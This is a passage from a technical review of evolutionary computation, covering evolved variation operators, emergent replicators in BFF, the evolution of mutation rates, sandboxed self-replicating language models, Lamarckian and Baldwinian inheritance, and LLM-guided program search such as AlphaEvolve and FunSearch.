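1. The system selects two parents by filtering the population on one test case at a time, in random order, keeping only the programs that do best on each. This helps to maintain diversity because programs with different strengths can become parents.
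2. It runs one parent with both parents' genomes available as data. The parent's code can copy, delete, duplicate or randomize parts of them, and what it leaves behind becomes the child. Instructions that read the problem's inputs do nothing at this stage.
3. It tests whether the child can itself produce varied offspring. The child makes several temporary offspring, which must differ from the child and from one another, and some must differ from it by different amounts.
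4. If the child fails, the system replaces it with a new random program. If that fails too, an empty program takes its place.

The test in step 3 extends a rule that all such systems have needed. If a program that copies itself exactly is reasonably good at the problem, its identical descendants soon fill the population and nothing further can change. Earlier systems prevented this by banning clones. Adding mutations from outside would also restore variation, but Spector and colleagues rejected this because it would remove the pressure on programs to generate useful variation themselves.

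AutoDoG solved a fairly hard programming problem, replacing the spaces in a text with line breaks and counting the other characters, in about 5 to 10% of runs. The best earlier systems, which used variation operators designed by people, solved it in about 50% of runs. Giving programs control over variation didn't make the search more effective on this problem, but it did make the variation itself evolve. In one ordinary run, children stayed within about 200 edits of their parents. In one successful AutoDoG run, half the children were within 20 edits of their parents, but others differed by almost 2,500, and clusters of distances appeared and died out. The lineage that solved the problem began with a random program that the system had inserted after another program failed the diversity test, so this outside rule also contributed to the success.

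Avida programs can also contain procedures for varying their offspring. Spector and colleagues report that such procedures rarely evolve there and have never contributed much to evolution. Avida's simulator supplies mutations anyway, so a program gains little by adding its own.

### Replicators from random code

The systems described so far began with programs that could already reproduce, or with rules that made programs reproduce. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) began with random bytes. Their main system, BFF, holds 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two heads, change or copy single bytes, and form loops. In each round, or epoch, the system joins programs into random pairs, runs each pair as one program, and then separates the halves. Because code and data share a space, a program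 can overwrite itself and its partner while it runs. The system has no fitness score, and it never adds or removes programs.

A replicator in BFF is a program that overwrites its partner with a copy of itself. The researchers detected replicators indirectly, by compressing the whole population, since many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes. Replicators took over in 40% of runs within 16,000 epochs. Switching off background mutation made little difference, and when the researchers also fixed the pattern of pairings, replicators took over in about 50% of runs.

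Few of these replicators could have been present from the start. Replicators took over within 128 epochs in only 3 of 1,000 runs, compared with 22% of runs in which the researchers had planted a working one. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other. But none arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although planted ones spread easily. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. A variant of the language that allowed a 25-byte replicator also produced none.

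Before a replicator can take over, it must appear and then spread, and the compression test could not distinguish these two steps. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Google team, introduced a test for individual replicators. The test runs a program with random partners through five rounds of copying and checks how much of it survives. The team used it to compare programs rewriting each other against two random processes, one that generated new programs and one that mutated existing ones.

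| Source of new programs | Average number tested before a replicator appeared |
|---|---|
| Programs rewriting each other | 5 million |
| New random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| New random programs, about half instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with a byte that helps align the heads made more common | 94,000 |
| Mutating one byte in 200, all bytes equally likely | 950 million |
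| Mutating one byte in 200, with the same bias toward instructions and the alignment byte | 1.9 million |

Knierim and colleagues conclude that well-tuned random mutation finds replicators at least as well as interaction does. The result depends on the tuning, because when all bytes were equally likely, mutation at one byte in 200 needed 190 times as many programs as interaction. The tuned version is directed variation, because researchers who knew what a replicator needed biased the changes toward it. Replicators still needed interaction to spread, since a process that mutates each program separately gives a replicator no way to copy itself into others.

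### Why mutation rates evolve too low

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) found in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* that when programs can change their own mutation rates, selection usually doesn't find the rate at which they adapt fastest. They first ran Avida at 15 fixed mutation rates for about 15,000 generations, with programs of 100 instructions and rewards for 77 logic functions. Final fitness was highest at about 4.6 mutations per program per generation. This is a much higher rate per instruction than the one that worked best for Gupta and colleagues, whose programs could grow and evolved for over ten times as many generations.

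The researchers then let each program inherit its mutation rate, with a 50% chance of a small change up or down at each reproduction. The rates ended far below the best one, whether they started above or below it. Populations held at the best rate reached a fitness of about $10^{14}$ times the ancestor's, on a logarithmic average, while those with evolving rates reached only about $10^{5}$ or $10^{1}$ times, depending on their starting rate.

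Selection favours low mutation rates because the harms of mutation come sooner than its benefits. At 4.6 mutations per copy, only about one offspring in a hundred ($e^{-4.6}$) is an exact copy, and many of the others carry harmful changes. A program that never mutates avoids this loss immediately. Clune and colleagues tested this by putting programs with the best long-term rate in competition with otherwise identical programs that could not mutate. The programs without mutation could not improve, but in all 50 runs they drove the others extinct in fewer than 40 generations, too soon for that disadvantage to matter.

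How close mutation rates evolve to the best value depends on how long a population has to wait for a helpful mutation. The researchers showed this by replacing Avida's usual rewards with a simple fitness rule they could control, and switching the direction of selection every 300 generations so that populations always had something to adapt to. When every step toward the optimum raised fitness, mutation rates evolved to nearly the best value. When programs had to cross a wide valley of low fitness to reach the next peak, the rates evolved to be orders of magnitude too low.

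In one set of competitions across a fitness valley, programs with a quarter of the best mutation rate took over in 24 of 250 runs. They took over in none when one program with the best rate started on the far side of the valley, so that its lineage didn't have to wait to cross. Low mutation rates also reinforce themselves, because when mutations are rarer, the next helpful one takes longer to appear, which gives even lower rates more time to spread.

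A changing environment can favour more variation. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes Earl and Deem's model of protein evolution, in which selection favoured larger genetic changes when the environment shifted faster or further. But change alone may not be enough. When Clune and colleagues periodically changed which functions Avida rewarded, mutation rates still evolved to be too low.

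### Language models that train their offspring

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, applied these ideas to small language models that reproduce. A model can't normally read its own weights, the numbers that training sets, so Hintze gave each one a genome in the form of text. Reproduction has two steps:

1. A sandboxed environment, which Hintze calls the box, runs the genome as a program. The program builds a new language model and trains it to recite the genome.
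2. The box prompts the trained model with "Let there be life!" and records what it writes. That text is the genome of the next generation.

The model samples each byte of its output from the probabilities it has learned. If it has memorized the genome imperfectly, it sometimes writes the wrong byte, and these errors are the mutations. The box fixes how random the sampling is, so a lineage can normally change its mutation rate only by changing how well its models memorize the genome.

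Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model from Anthropic, wrote the ancestral genomes. The simplest was 1,791 bytes long. Over three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal because nearly every byte was working code. In a version with added comments, a harmless change to one comment appeared in all 20 of the mutant's children, showing that mutations were heritable. When Hintze gave nine leading models a description of the box and asked for a genome, five wrote one that worked for at least two generations.

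Hintze built a deliberately poor replicator to see whether selection could improve copying. Its genome contained 48 lines of simple arithmetic, called genes, that together set the model's size and how it was trained. A mutation in one gene changed these settings slightly without breaking the program. This ancestor learned so slowly that only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies.

Hintze started a population of 100 such replicators, each limited to 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion on training and one trillion on each offspring, so it could produce 24. The next generation consisted of 100 offspring drawn at random. Replicators that copied accurately left more working offspring, and those that used fewer operations left more offspring overall.

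In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 worked. By generation 16, 88 worked, and on average 92% of their offspring were exact copies. All 88 had inherited the same two mutations, each of which deleted a line break between two genes. The program that read the genes could not interpret the merged line, so both genes stopped having any effect. The first mutation made the model slightly wider and let it train for longer. Its first carrier made 12 exact copies among 21 offspring, compared with the ancestor's 2 among 24. The second disabled a gene that held the learning rate down, which raised the rate 2.5-fold, and its first carrier made 21 exact copies among 25 offspring. Evolution by random error had made copying more accurate, which reduced the supply of further errors.

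An earlier population shows why fitness has to count working offspring. The box chose that population's parents by how few resources their training used. In generation 17, a mutant with ruined genes, which barely trained its model, filled 99 of the 100 parent places. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

### What selection kept and what drifted

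Populations took too much computation to run for hundreds of generations, so Hintze also followed single lineages, replacing the parent at each step with one of its best offspring. In one lineage, the genome included a controller, a string of 64 letters that steered a simulated agent. The agent had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones, and it had a blind spot, so it needed to remember what it had seen. The lineage's ancestor handled 47.5% of the trials correctly, about as many as a random controller.

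This lineage also had what Hintze calls a self-mutator. Before the new model was trained, the genome's code made eight copies of the genome and replaced about one in 16 of the controller's letters with random ones. The model therefore learned to be certain about the copying code and uncertain about the controller. The genome's offspring differed from it by about four letters in the controller, and on average 16 of 20 were identical to it everywhere else.

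The lineage reached a perfect score in 107 steps, but it was no faster than an ordinary hill climber, a program that mutated the 64 letters directly and kept the best result. At step 25, the lineage scored 0.875, while 30 hill-climbing runs averaged 0.89. The self-mutator controlled where changes fell, but the new letters were still random. Its benefit was that the controller could vary without destroying the code that copied it.

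Hintze gave two other lineages material that selection ignored. Both were selected for accurate, cheap copying.

- **A story.** One genome carried an abridged short story of 2,141 bytes as comments. After 300 steps the story had lost its title and many letters, two deletions had cut it to 1,282 bytes, and its measured meaning had moved steadily away from the original. The cost of copying meanwhile fell more than 20,000-fold.
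- **Facts.** Another genome carried 100 questions with answers, on which its models trained. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had changed, and the model answered 84 questions correctly instead of 100.

These changes are mostly neutral drift, though the story was under some selection because a shorter one took fewer resources to copy. Neither the story nor the facts determined what the programs pursued, so the changes are not goal drift. But they show that a lineage can keep improving at what it is selected for while losing other things it inherited. Even the self-mutator decayed when a mutation at step 97 left it unable to write three of the twelve possible letters. Selection on the task score did not prevent this.

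### When perfect copying ends evolution

Retraining a model in every generation takes a lot of computation. In another set of experiments, Hintze used the model's weights as the genome. Each model wrote a short program that copied the model's weights, changed a few of them at random and saved the result as the offspring. The text it wrote also contained a controller for the block-catching task, and models with better controllers had more offspring. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations.

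No population came close to solving the task. Average accuracy rose from 50% to between 57% and 60% and then stalled. Most mutations that had any effect damaged the copying code, which made up about 70% of the program text. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out.

Twelve other populations at that rate survived by no longer mutating. In each, a mutation had independently inserted the same two characters into the line that altered the weights, turning the rest of the line into an ignored comment. The models then copied their weights exactly. Such a model spreads because none of its offspring carries a fatal mutation, just as the programs that couldn't mutate beat their competitors in Avida.

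With perfect copying, only the selection term of the Price equation remains, and selection can raise mean fitness until one type has taken over and no variation is left. Hintze points out that organisms don't reach this state, because accurate copying takes resources and chance limits how far selection can improve accuracy. Software can copy a file perfectly using almost no resources.

Banning exact copies did not solve the problem. When Hintze gave every exact copy a fitness of zero, all 80 further populations died out, either because damage accumulated or because too few offspring differed from their parents. AutoDoG's ban worked better, perhaps because AutoDoG replaced rejected programs with new random ones and required offspring to vary by different amounts. Most Avida experiments also maintain variation from outside the programs, avoiding the problem by imposing a mutation rate that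 programs can't switch off.

A large model could also reproduce imperfectly by teaching its offspring. Hintze tried this for one generation with Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial language model with 0.6 billion weights. The child started with random weights and trained on text the parent had written and on a genome containing the code for the process. After two billion tokens, which took about two days on a rented data-centre processor, 13 of the 16 genomes the child wrote were viable. But the child answered only 28 of 100 factual questions, compared with the parent's 79, and on standard benchmarks it recovered about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing. It differed from its parent mainly in having lost knowledge, which gives selection little useful variation.

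Hintze suggests a way to combine faithful copying with variation that would take less compute. A model would copy its weights exactly, then train the copy further on a body of text that the copy also inherits and alters. The offspring would keep what its parent had learned and add to it. Hintze calls this "Lamarckian self-modification" but has not tested it.

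## Passing on what was learned

Researchers have tested Lamarckian inheritance since the 1990s, in simulated robots and in programs much simpler than language models. Their results seem contradictory at first. Inherited learning often speeds up adaptation, but it can also trap a search at a mediocre solution or leave offspring with the wrong skills when the environment changes.

### Three ways to combine learning and evolution

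*A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) treats the three main schemes as variants of one procedure. A parent produces a mutated copy of itself, and the system scores the copy and uses the score to determine whether to keep it in the population. The schemes differ in whether the copy can learn before it is scored and, if it can, whether it passes on the version from before or after learning.

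Suppose a program is a string of four bits. The mutated copy is 0011, which scores 1, and learning turns it into 0000, which scores 3.

| Scheme | What happens | Score that selection uses | Genotype that offspring inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The copy does not learn | 1 | 0011 |
| Baldwinian | The copy learns, but its genotype stays the same | 3 | 0011 |
| Lamarckian | The copy learns, and the result replaces its genotype | 3 | 0000 |

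Offspring may then mutate again under any of the schemes. Some researchers also use "Darwinian" for populations that learn but pass on only what they were born with. Those populations are Baldwinian in the terms used here.

In the Price equation, Baldwinian learning acts through fitness because it changes which programs reproduce. Lamarckian learning also changes what offspring inherit, so it affects the transmission term.

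A Lamarckian system needs a way to write an improvement back into the genotype. This is trivial if learning edits the genotype directly, as in the four-bit example. It is much harder if the genotype only describes how to build the individual, because the system has to find a change to the description that would produce the learned result. Bacteria avoid this problem with CRISPR, an example given in *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013). This immune system inserts pieces of a virus's genetic sequence into the bacterium's genome, which protects the descendants that inherit them.

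### The Baldwin effect

In 1896, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued that learning can guide evolution even if offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Individuals that learn a useful behaviour leave more offspring, so selection favours genotypes that make that behaviour easy to learn.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated an extreme case. Each organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one exact arrangement of them improved its fitness. Each connection had its own gene, which took one of three forms. A 1 meant the connection was present, a 0 meant it was absent, and a ? left a switch for the organism to set during its life. The organism tried random switch settings and stopped if it found the right arrangement.

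Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes is no fitter than one with none, so the population can only find the correct arrangement by chance, among 2^20 (about a million) possibilities. Learning lets selection favor organisms that are partly right. If ten genes are correct and the other ten are switches, the organism has 1,024 settings to try, and 1,000 random trials would give it a 62% chance of success. With 15 correct genes and five switches, it has only 32 settings to try, so it would almost certainly succeed, and much sooner.

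The learning populations found the arrangement after producing far fewer than a million organisms, while the populations without learning never found it. Learning also helped the solution survive mating. When a non-learning organism had all the right genes, mating usually broke up the combination, so the organism left on average fewer than one equally good descendant. Offspring that could learn were able to fill in some of what they had not inherited.

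The effect resembles that of the graded rewards in the Avida experiment by Lenski and colleagues, except that the organisms' own learning provides the credit for partial solutions. Hinton and Nowlan point out that the effect matters only where evolution alone would make slow progress. If small genetic improvements already raise fitness, learning helps less.

The Baldwin effect does not necessarily move the whole behaviour into the genes. Once only a few switches remained, organisms set them so quickly that replacing them with fixed genes offered little benefit. The pressure to replace them depends on the drawbacks of learning. In *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, Turney complains that several researchers had studied only the benefits of learning, and argues that Lamarckian algorithms are not better than Baldwinian ones for most problems in evolutionary computing.

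### How inherited learning can trap a search

An early comparison supports Turney's second point. In *Lamarckian evolution, the Baldwin effect and function optimization*, Whitley, Gordon and Mathias (1994) modelled a simple genetic algorithm with and without local search, a basic form of learning that tries small changes and keeps improvements. On some functions, the Lamarckian version and the version without learning both settled on the same local optimum, while the Baldwinian version reached the best solution. Their mathematical analysis covered only four-bit strings in an infinitely large population, so it established that such cases exist but not how the difference grows with problem size.

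Benito and colleagues worked this out for a family of deliberately misleading problems. A string of $n$ bits is divided into blocks of $k$ bits, and the goal is to fill every block with ones. Each completed block, counting from the left, earns $k$ points. The first incomplete block earns more points the fewer ones it has, up to $k-1$ points for all zeros. With $k=4$, this block scores as follows:

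| First incomplete block | Points | Where local search takes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 3 | Stays at 0000 |
| 0001 | 2 | Back to 0000 |
| 0011 | 1 | Back to 0000 |
| 0111 | 0 | On to 1111, which completes the block |

Each scheme has its own way out of 0000:

- **Darwinian.** Any string with one, two or three ones scores worse than 0000, so selection rejects it. A single mutation event has to flip all four bits.
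- **Lamarckian.** Flipping three bits at once is enough, because local search flips the fourth. If only one or two bits flip, local search undoes the change and writes 0000 back into the genotype.
- **Baldwinian.** A string such as 0011 gets the same score as 0000, since local search leads from one to the other. But its genotype remains 0011, so the population can wander towards 0111 one bit at a time without losing fitness.

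The expected number of rounds of mutation and selection grows in proportion to $n^{k+1}$ for the Darwinian scheme, $n^k$ for the Lamarckian and $n^2$ for the Baldwinian. With $n = 100$ bits and blocks of $k = 4$, that gives $10^{10}$, $10^8$ and $10^4$ rounds, ignoring constant factors. Counting the work done by local search narrows the gap. If each step of local search requires checking all $n$ neighbouring strings, the Lamarckian scheme takes about as much work as the Darwinian one, and the work for the Baldwinian scheme rises to $n^4$. The Baldwinian scheme then takes the most work of the three for blocks of two bits, about the same as the others for blocks of three, and the least for blocks of four or more.

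The same paper compared the schemes on thousands of graphs. One task was to find the largest set of points in which no two are connected. On one group of large graphs, the Darwinian scheme found sets of 30.7 points on average, the Lamarckian 37.8 and the Baldwinian 42.1, compared with 45.6 for a specialized program. On a second task, dividing a graph in two to cut as many connections as possible, the two learning schemes were nearly tied. The Baldwinian populations also stayed more varied than the Lamarckian ones, probably because write-back turns different starting points into the same few local optima.

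Each scheme could score 40,000 candidates, but this budget did not include local search, so the learning schemes used more computation. Baldwinian search was usually the slowest, since each generation has to repeat its parents' learning. On another group of large graphs, it took nearly six times as long as Lamarckian search and found sets of about the same size.

### Charging for learning and replication

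Local search used a lot of computing time, but it did not reduce a program's chance of reproducing. In *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution*, Thomsen and Rasmussen (2023) made learning compete with reproduction for resources. In their simulation, an agent's fitness is the fraction of its ten bits that match a target string, which represents the environment. Fitter agents gather resources faster. When an agent has enough, it divides, and its daughter replaces a random member of the population.

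Learning agents sometimes flip one of their own bits at random, pay a fee, and flip it back if their income falls. A second gene, called curiosity, controls how often they do this. Lamarckian agents pass on their current bits without error. Baldwinian agents pass on the bits they were born with, and like Darwinian agents they make random copying errors.

With a fixed target and low fees, the Lamarckian population improved fastest. Selection favoured more curiosity at first, but once most bits were correct, most flips were harmful, and curiosity eventually fell to zero. This resembles the evolution of low mutation rates in Avida. The Baldwinian agents also improved quickly during their lives, but their genotypes improved more slowly than those of the Darwinian agents because learning fees delayed their reproduction.

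In these separate populations, the Lamarckian agents stayed well ahead when learning used 0.1 units. They fell behind only when that amount reached 9 units, close to the 10 needed to reproduce, or when the researchers made learning very rare. Since Lamarckian agents copied themselves without error, learning was their only source of new variation.

Thomsen and Rasmussen then put all three types in one population and made the learners use more resources to reproduce. They assumed that Baldwinian agents need extra machinery for learning, and that Lamarckian agents need still more to encode what they have learned. If Baldwinian agents needed twice the resources of Darwinian ones, for example, Lamarckian agents needed four times as much. With a fixed target, Lamarckian agents usually won until they needed more than about 3.2 times the Darwinian amount. Above that, Baldwinian agents often won if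 learning required few extra resources, and Darwinian agents won if it required many. These thresholds are approximate because running many simulations for every combination of resource requirements was impractical.

The simulation also favours Lamarckian agents because each correct bit raises fitness regardless of the other bits, which leaves no local optima where write-back could trap them.

### Conflicting results in changing environments

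If the environment changes once and then stays the same, inherited learning has a clear advantage when well-adapted individuals are rare. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population whose members choose between two actions. The best strategy is to choose the first action with probability $p_{\text{old}}$ before the change and $p_{\text{new}}$ after it. A share $q_0$ of the population already follows the new strategy.

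Without learning or mutation, the population adapts only as this group spreads. The group's growth advantage per generation is

$$\Delta = p_{\text{new}} \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}} + (1-p_{\text{new}})\ln\frac{1-p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}.$$

When few agents start with the right strategy, the expected time to adapt grows in proportion to $\ln(1/q_0)/\Delta$. If none do, the population never adapts without Lamarckian inheritance. With Lamarckian inheritance, the other agents close a fraction $\lambda$ of their remaining gap in each generation, so the population can adapt even if none started with the right strategy.

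But inherited learning isn't always faster in the long run. The growth the population loses through poor choices shrinks at a rate of $2\Delta$ per generation without learning and $-2\ln(1-\lambda)$ with it, so learning is faster only if $\lambda > 1 - e^{-\Delta}$. Closing 2% of the gap per generation is enough for a shift from 0.5 to 0.6, but a shift from 0.2 to 0.8 requires more than 56%. Slow learning can hold a population back because it makes the two groups more alike, so selection has less difference to act on.

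Lo and Zhao assume that learning always moves towards the best strategy and that the environment doesn't change again. When changes keep coming, what a parent learned may be out of date before its offspring can use it. Sasaki and Tokoro (1999) studied this in *Evolving Learnable Neural Networks under Changing Environments with Various Rates of Inheritance*, using neural networks that learned to tell food from poison. They varied how much of the parents' learning the offspring inherited, and populations that inherited none of it adapted best when the environment changed.

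A second simulation found a similar disadvantage. Paenke, Sendhoff and colleagues (2007), in *On the Adaptive Disadvantage of Lamarckianism in Rapidly Changing Environments*, report that Lamarckian inheritance lets genotypes adapt faster to new conditions but may leave the population less prepared for later changes. They suggest this could help explain why such inheritance is rare in nature.

Thomsen and Rasmussen found the opposite when learning took few resources and all types needed the same amount to reproduce. They scrambled the target string every 100 time steps, and average fitness was 0.67 for Lamarckian agents, 0.60 for Baldwinian and 0.52 for Darwinian, where random bits would score 0.50. The Lamarckian agents did best partly because each environment lasted for roughly two generations, so a daughter could often use what its mother had learned. The new target was also unrelated to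 the old one, so outdated bits were no worse than random ones. When Baldwinian agents needed at least 20% more resources to reproduce than Darwinian agents, and Lamarckian agents at least 20% more than Baldwinian ones, the Lamarckian agents lost their lead in the environments with the largest and most frequent changes.

Experiments with simulated robots gave stronger evidence for inheritance. In *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments*, Luo, Miras and colleagues (2024) evolved the robots' bodies and controllers for 30 generations. Every robot went through 280 learning trials, but only the Lamarckian robots passed what they learned to their offspring. The genotype stored controller settings for every position a joint could occupy, so a robot could save its learned settings under the positions of its own joints, and offspring with different bodies could still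 use them.

The terrain either stayed the same or switched between flat and rugged two or five times per run. Lamarckian robots did better than the others in all six conditions. They were ahead by about 33% at the end of the runs that started on rugged ground and switched five times. Their performance dropped suddenly when the ground changed from flat to rugged, but it recovered in the next generation. The other robots kept declining for another generation or two.

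### When change is both conflicting and unpredictable

de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, propose that two variables explain the disagreement. One is conflict, meaning whether the new environment requires behaviour that would have failed in the old one. The other is whether an individual can predict which behaviour the current environment requires.

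They tested this with soft robots made of 5 to 25 blocks in a two-dimensional simulator. Each robot had to travel as far as possible in 500 time steps. Its body evolved by random mutation, and it had 50 attempts to improve its controller, a small neural network with 321 adjustable numbers. The researchers ran every condition with two learning methods. Bayesian optimization explores widely, using a statistical model to choose which settings to try next. Reinforcement learning gradually adjusts the controller according to reward, and is better at refining one that already works.

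Lamarckian offspring started with their parent's best controller or, under Bayesian optimization, its eight best. The comparison robots also learned, but they inherited the settings their parent had been born with, plus small mutations. The paper calls these robots Darwinian, though in this report's terms they are Baldwinian. Each condition was run 20 times, with a population of 100 robots over 100 generations.

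| | The robot can predict what it needs | The robot cannot predict it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old skills still work** | Rugged ground that never changes: inheritance helped | Rugged ground that changes at random: inheritance helped |
| **Old skills backfire** | The goal direction alternates, and a sensor shows it: inheritance helped | The goal direction alternates, with no sensor: inheritance hurt |

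On rugged ground, Lamarckian robots did better at every rate of change, although their advantage was greatest when the ground didn't change. A gait that works on one bumpy surface tends to work on another.

In the conflicting task, robots on flat ground had to travel right in one generation and left in the next. Without a sensor, a controller that scored well by going far to the right scored just as badly when the goal was on the left. Lamarckian offspring therefore inherited controllers already trained to go the wrong way, and with both learning methods they did worse than the comparison robots. The effect was worse with reinforcement learning, probably because it explores less and so is less able to move away from a bad starting point.

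The researchers then gave each controller an extra sensor input showing the direction of the goal. Lamarckian robots now did better than the comparison robots, which the sensor didn't help, and the combination of Lamarckian inheritance and reinforcement learning went from worst to best. The researchers also tested inherited controllers before any further learning. Even with the sensor, these controllers transferred poorly at first, but after a few generations they worked in both directions. Inheritance had let the lineage build up a more general skill than one robot could learn in 50 attempts.

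The direction alternated regularly, but it was "unpredictable" to a robot, which had no way to tell which generation it belonged to. Copying controllers from grandparents instead of parents might have worked even without a sensor, though the paper's experiments did not include this.

The explanation fits most of the earlier results. A learned food preference becomes dangerous if the food can become poison, while robots that move from flat to rugged ground still need to walk. But this classifies the earlier experiments after their results were known, and the new evidence for conflict comes from a single task with exactly opposite goals that switched every generation. Most real changes would make some old skills useless, leave others intact, and happen less regularly.

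A rough calculation shows how conflict and frequency might trade off. Suppose inherited learning raises an offspring's score by 10 points when the task stays the same and lowers it by 30 when the task reverses. If the task reverses with probability $p$ in each generation, inheritance helps on average when $10(1-p) > 30p$, which means the task reverses less than once every four generations. The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores skills that build up over several generations.

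### Agents that inherit memories, prompts and tools

An agent built on a language model can keep notes about past tasks, revise its prompt, or write small programs to use as tools. If it bases these on experience and its successors receive them, the inheritance is Lamarckian. Passing on what was learned is easier than in robots because the system only has to copy text or code. But the copy includes only what the agent wrote down, and a short note may leave out whatever made the agent successful.

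The note may also be wrong. The robots tested each controller and passed on the ones that had travelled farthest, but an agent can write a plausible lesson from a failure without testing it. The lesson may do little about that failure, as He's analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine suggested. Lo and Zhao assume in their model that learning always moves in the right direction, so the speeds they found don't carry over directly to software agents.

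The distinction between conflict and predictability probably does apply to software agents. A tool that runs a project's tests should remain useful on many similar projects, but a note about the order of a function's inputs becomes harmful if a new software version reverses them. If the note records the version and the agent can check which one is installed, the version number serves the same purpose as the robots' direction sensor. A language model may not need several generations to learn to use this information, because it can read the note and infer that it no longer applies. The robots could not do this because their inherited settings controlled their movements from the start.

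Thomsen and Rasmussen assumed that Lamarckian agents need the most resources to reproduce, but copying a file of notes takes almost none. Using the notes takes more, because an agent has to process the inherited text each time. An ever-growing memory could therefore put a lineage at a disadvantage where agents pay for computation, as they did in Pilgrim and colleagues' token-charging market.

Agents can also copy notes from agents other than their parents. A useful lesson can then spread through the population before the agent that discovered it reproduces. Mistakes can spread the same way, and inherited memories can lead language-model agents into harmful behaviour. Simulations in which individuals inherit only from their parents omit this kind of copying.

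An experiment on agents could borrow the robot studies' design by comparing two populations that both take notes while they work. In the first, each new agent would start with the notes its parent started with. In the second, it would also inherit what its parent had learned. Comparing note-taking agents with agents that never take notes would not separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of inheriting what was learned. The first population would be Baldwinian, so selection could still favour prompts that help agents learn quickly.

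## How a language model proposes mutations

A population can also benefit from learning that took place before it existed. A language model can learn from human-written code how programmers change their programs, and then replace the random process that produces mutations. The rest of the evolutionary algorithm needs few changes.

### One cycle of the search

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system whose main loop is typical. The user supplies a complete starting program, marks the parts that the model may change, and writes a function that scores the results. The system then repeats one cycle:

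```
archive = [starting program and its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = choose(archive)
    prompt = instructions + examples and scores + parent and score
    edit   = language_model(prompt)
    child  = apply(edit, parent)
    if child fails a quick test: discard it and start again
    score  = evaluate(child)
    if keep(child, score): add child to archive
```

1. The system draws a parent from the archive, along with a few other programs as examples.
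2. It builds a prompt from their code and scores. The prompt can also include the output of earlier runs, equations or research papers.
3. The model writes an edit, usually as pairs of passages. The first passage in each pair is the exact code to find, and the second is its replacement. For short programs, the model can rewrite the whole text.
4. The system applies the edit and runs the child on easy tests, then on harder ones if it does well enough. This saves computation on faulty programs.
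5. It stores promising children with their scores, so that later prompts can include them.

Systems differ in where selection enters this cycle. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, discards programs that exceed their time or memory limits or produce invalid output, and keeps all the others, so selection mostly happens when it chooses parents. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, explain the procedure. FunSearch divides its population into separate "islands" and picks one at random. Within the island, it groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, and chooses group $i$, with overall score $s_i$, with probability

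$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. If two groups score 10 and 8, the better one is 7.4 times as likely to supply a parent when $T = 1$, but only 2.7 times as likely when $T = 2$. FunSearch lowers $T$ as an island gains programs, then periodically resets it. Within a group, it favours shorter programs. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

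FunSearch usually puts two programs in the prompt, labeled version 0 and version 1 in order of score. The prompt ends with the heading of an empty version 2, which the model completes. The model can combine ideas from both programs, so the new program may have two parents.

OpenEvolve, an open-source system that resembles AlphaEvolve, also applies selection when it stores programs. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) uses it to evolve rules for what a language model should delete from its working memory. Each island has a grid that sorts programs by length and by how unusual their code is. A child enters the grid only if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the program already there. An unusual but mediocre program can therefore outlast a good one that is replaced by a slightly better program of the same kind.

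### Repairing several bugs at once

The method began with *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022). Romera-Paredes and colleagues credit that work as the first to show that a language model and an automatic scorer could form a self-improvement loop. Lehman and colleagues used a "diff model", trained on changes programmers had made to files on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each change came with a commit message, a short note about its purpose. Given a program and a message such as "Fixed bugs", the model writes a change that a programmer might have made.

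To compare this operator with random mutation, the researchers damaged a short function that determines whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. Its two working lines were:

```
bit_sum = sum([b1, b2, b3, b4])
return bit_sum % 2
```

The test used up to five bugs, added one at a time. The first four renamed the variables in the sum, turning `b1` into `c1`, then `b2` into `c2`, and so on. The fifth changed the final 2 to a 3. An operator had to repair every bug in a single step and had many independent attempts to do so.

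The random operator replaced some of the nodes in the program's tree of operations and their inputs with other nodes. Its success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs increased, and it never repaired all five in 100,000 attempts. The 300-million-parameter diff model did about as well with four bugs as with one. Its success rate dropped with five, but it still repaired all of them in some attempts.

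The exponential fall is what independent changes would produce. If a mutation makes any particular correction with probability $p$, it makes $k$ of them together with probability $p^k$. With an invented $p$ of 1 in 20, repairing one bug takes 20 attempts on average, and repairing five takes 3.2 million. A language model's changes depend on each other because it writes each piece of code in light of what it has already written. The chance that it makes corrections $e_1$ to $e_k$ is

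$$P(e_1)\,P(e_2 \mid e_1)\cdots P(e_k \mid e_1,\ldots,e_{k-1}).$$

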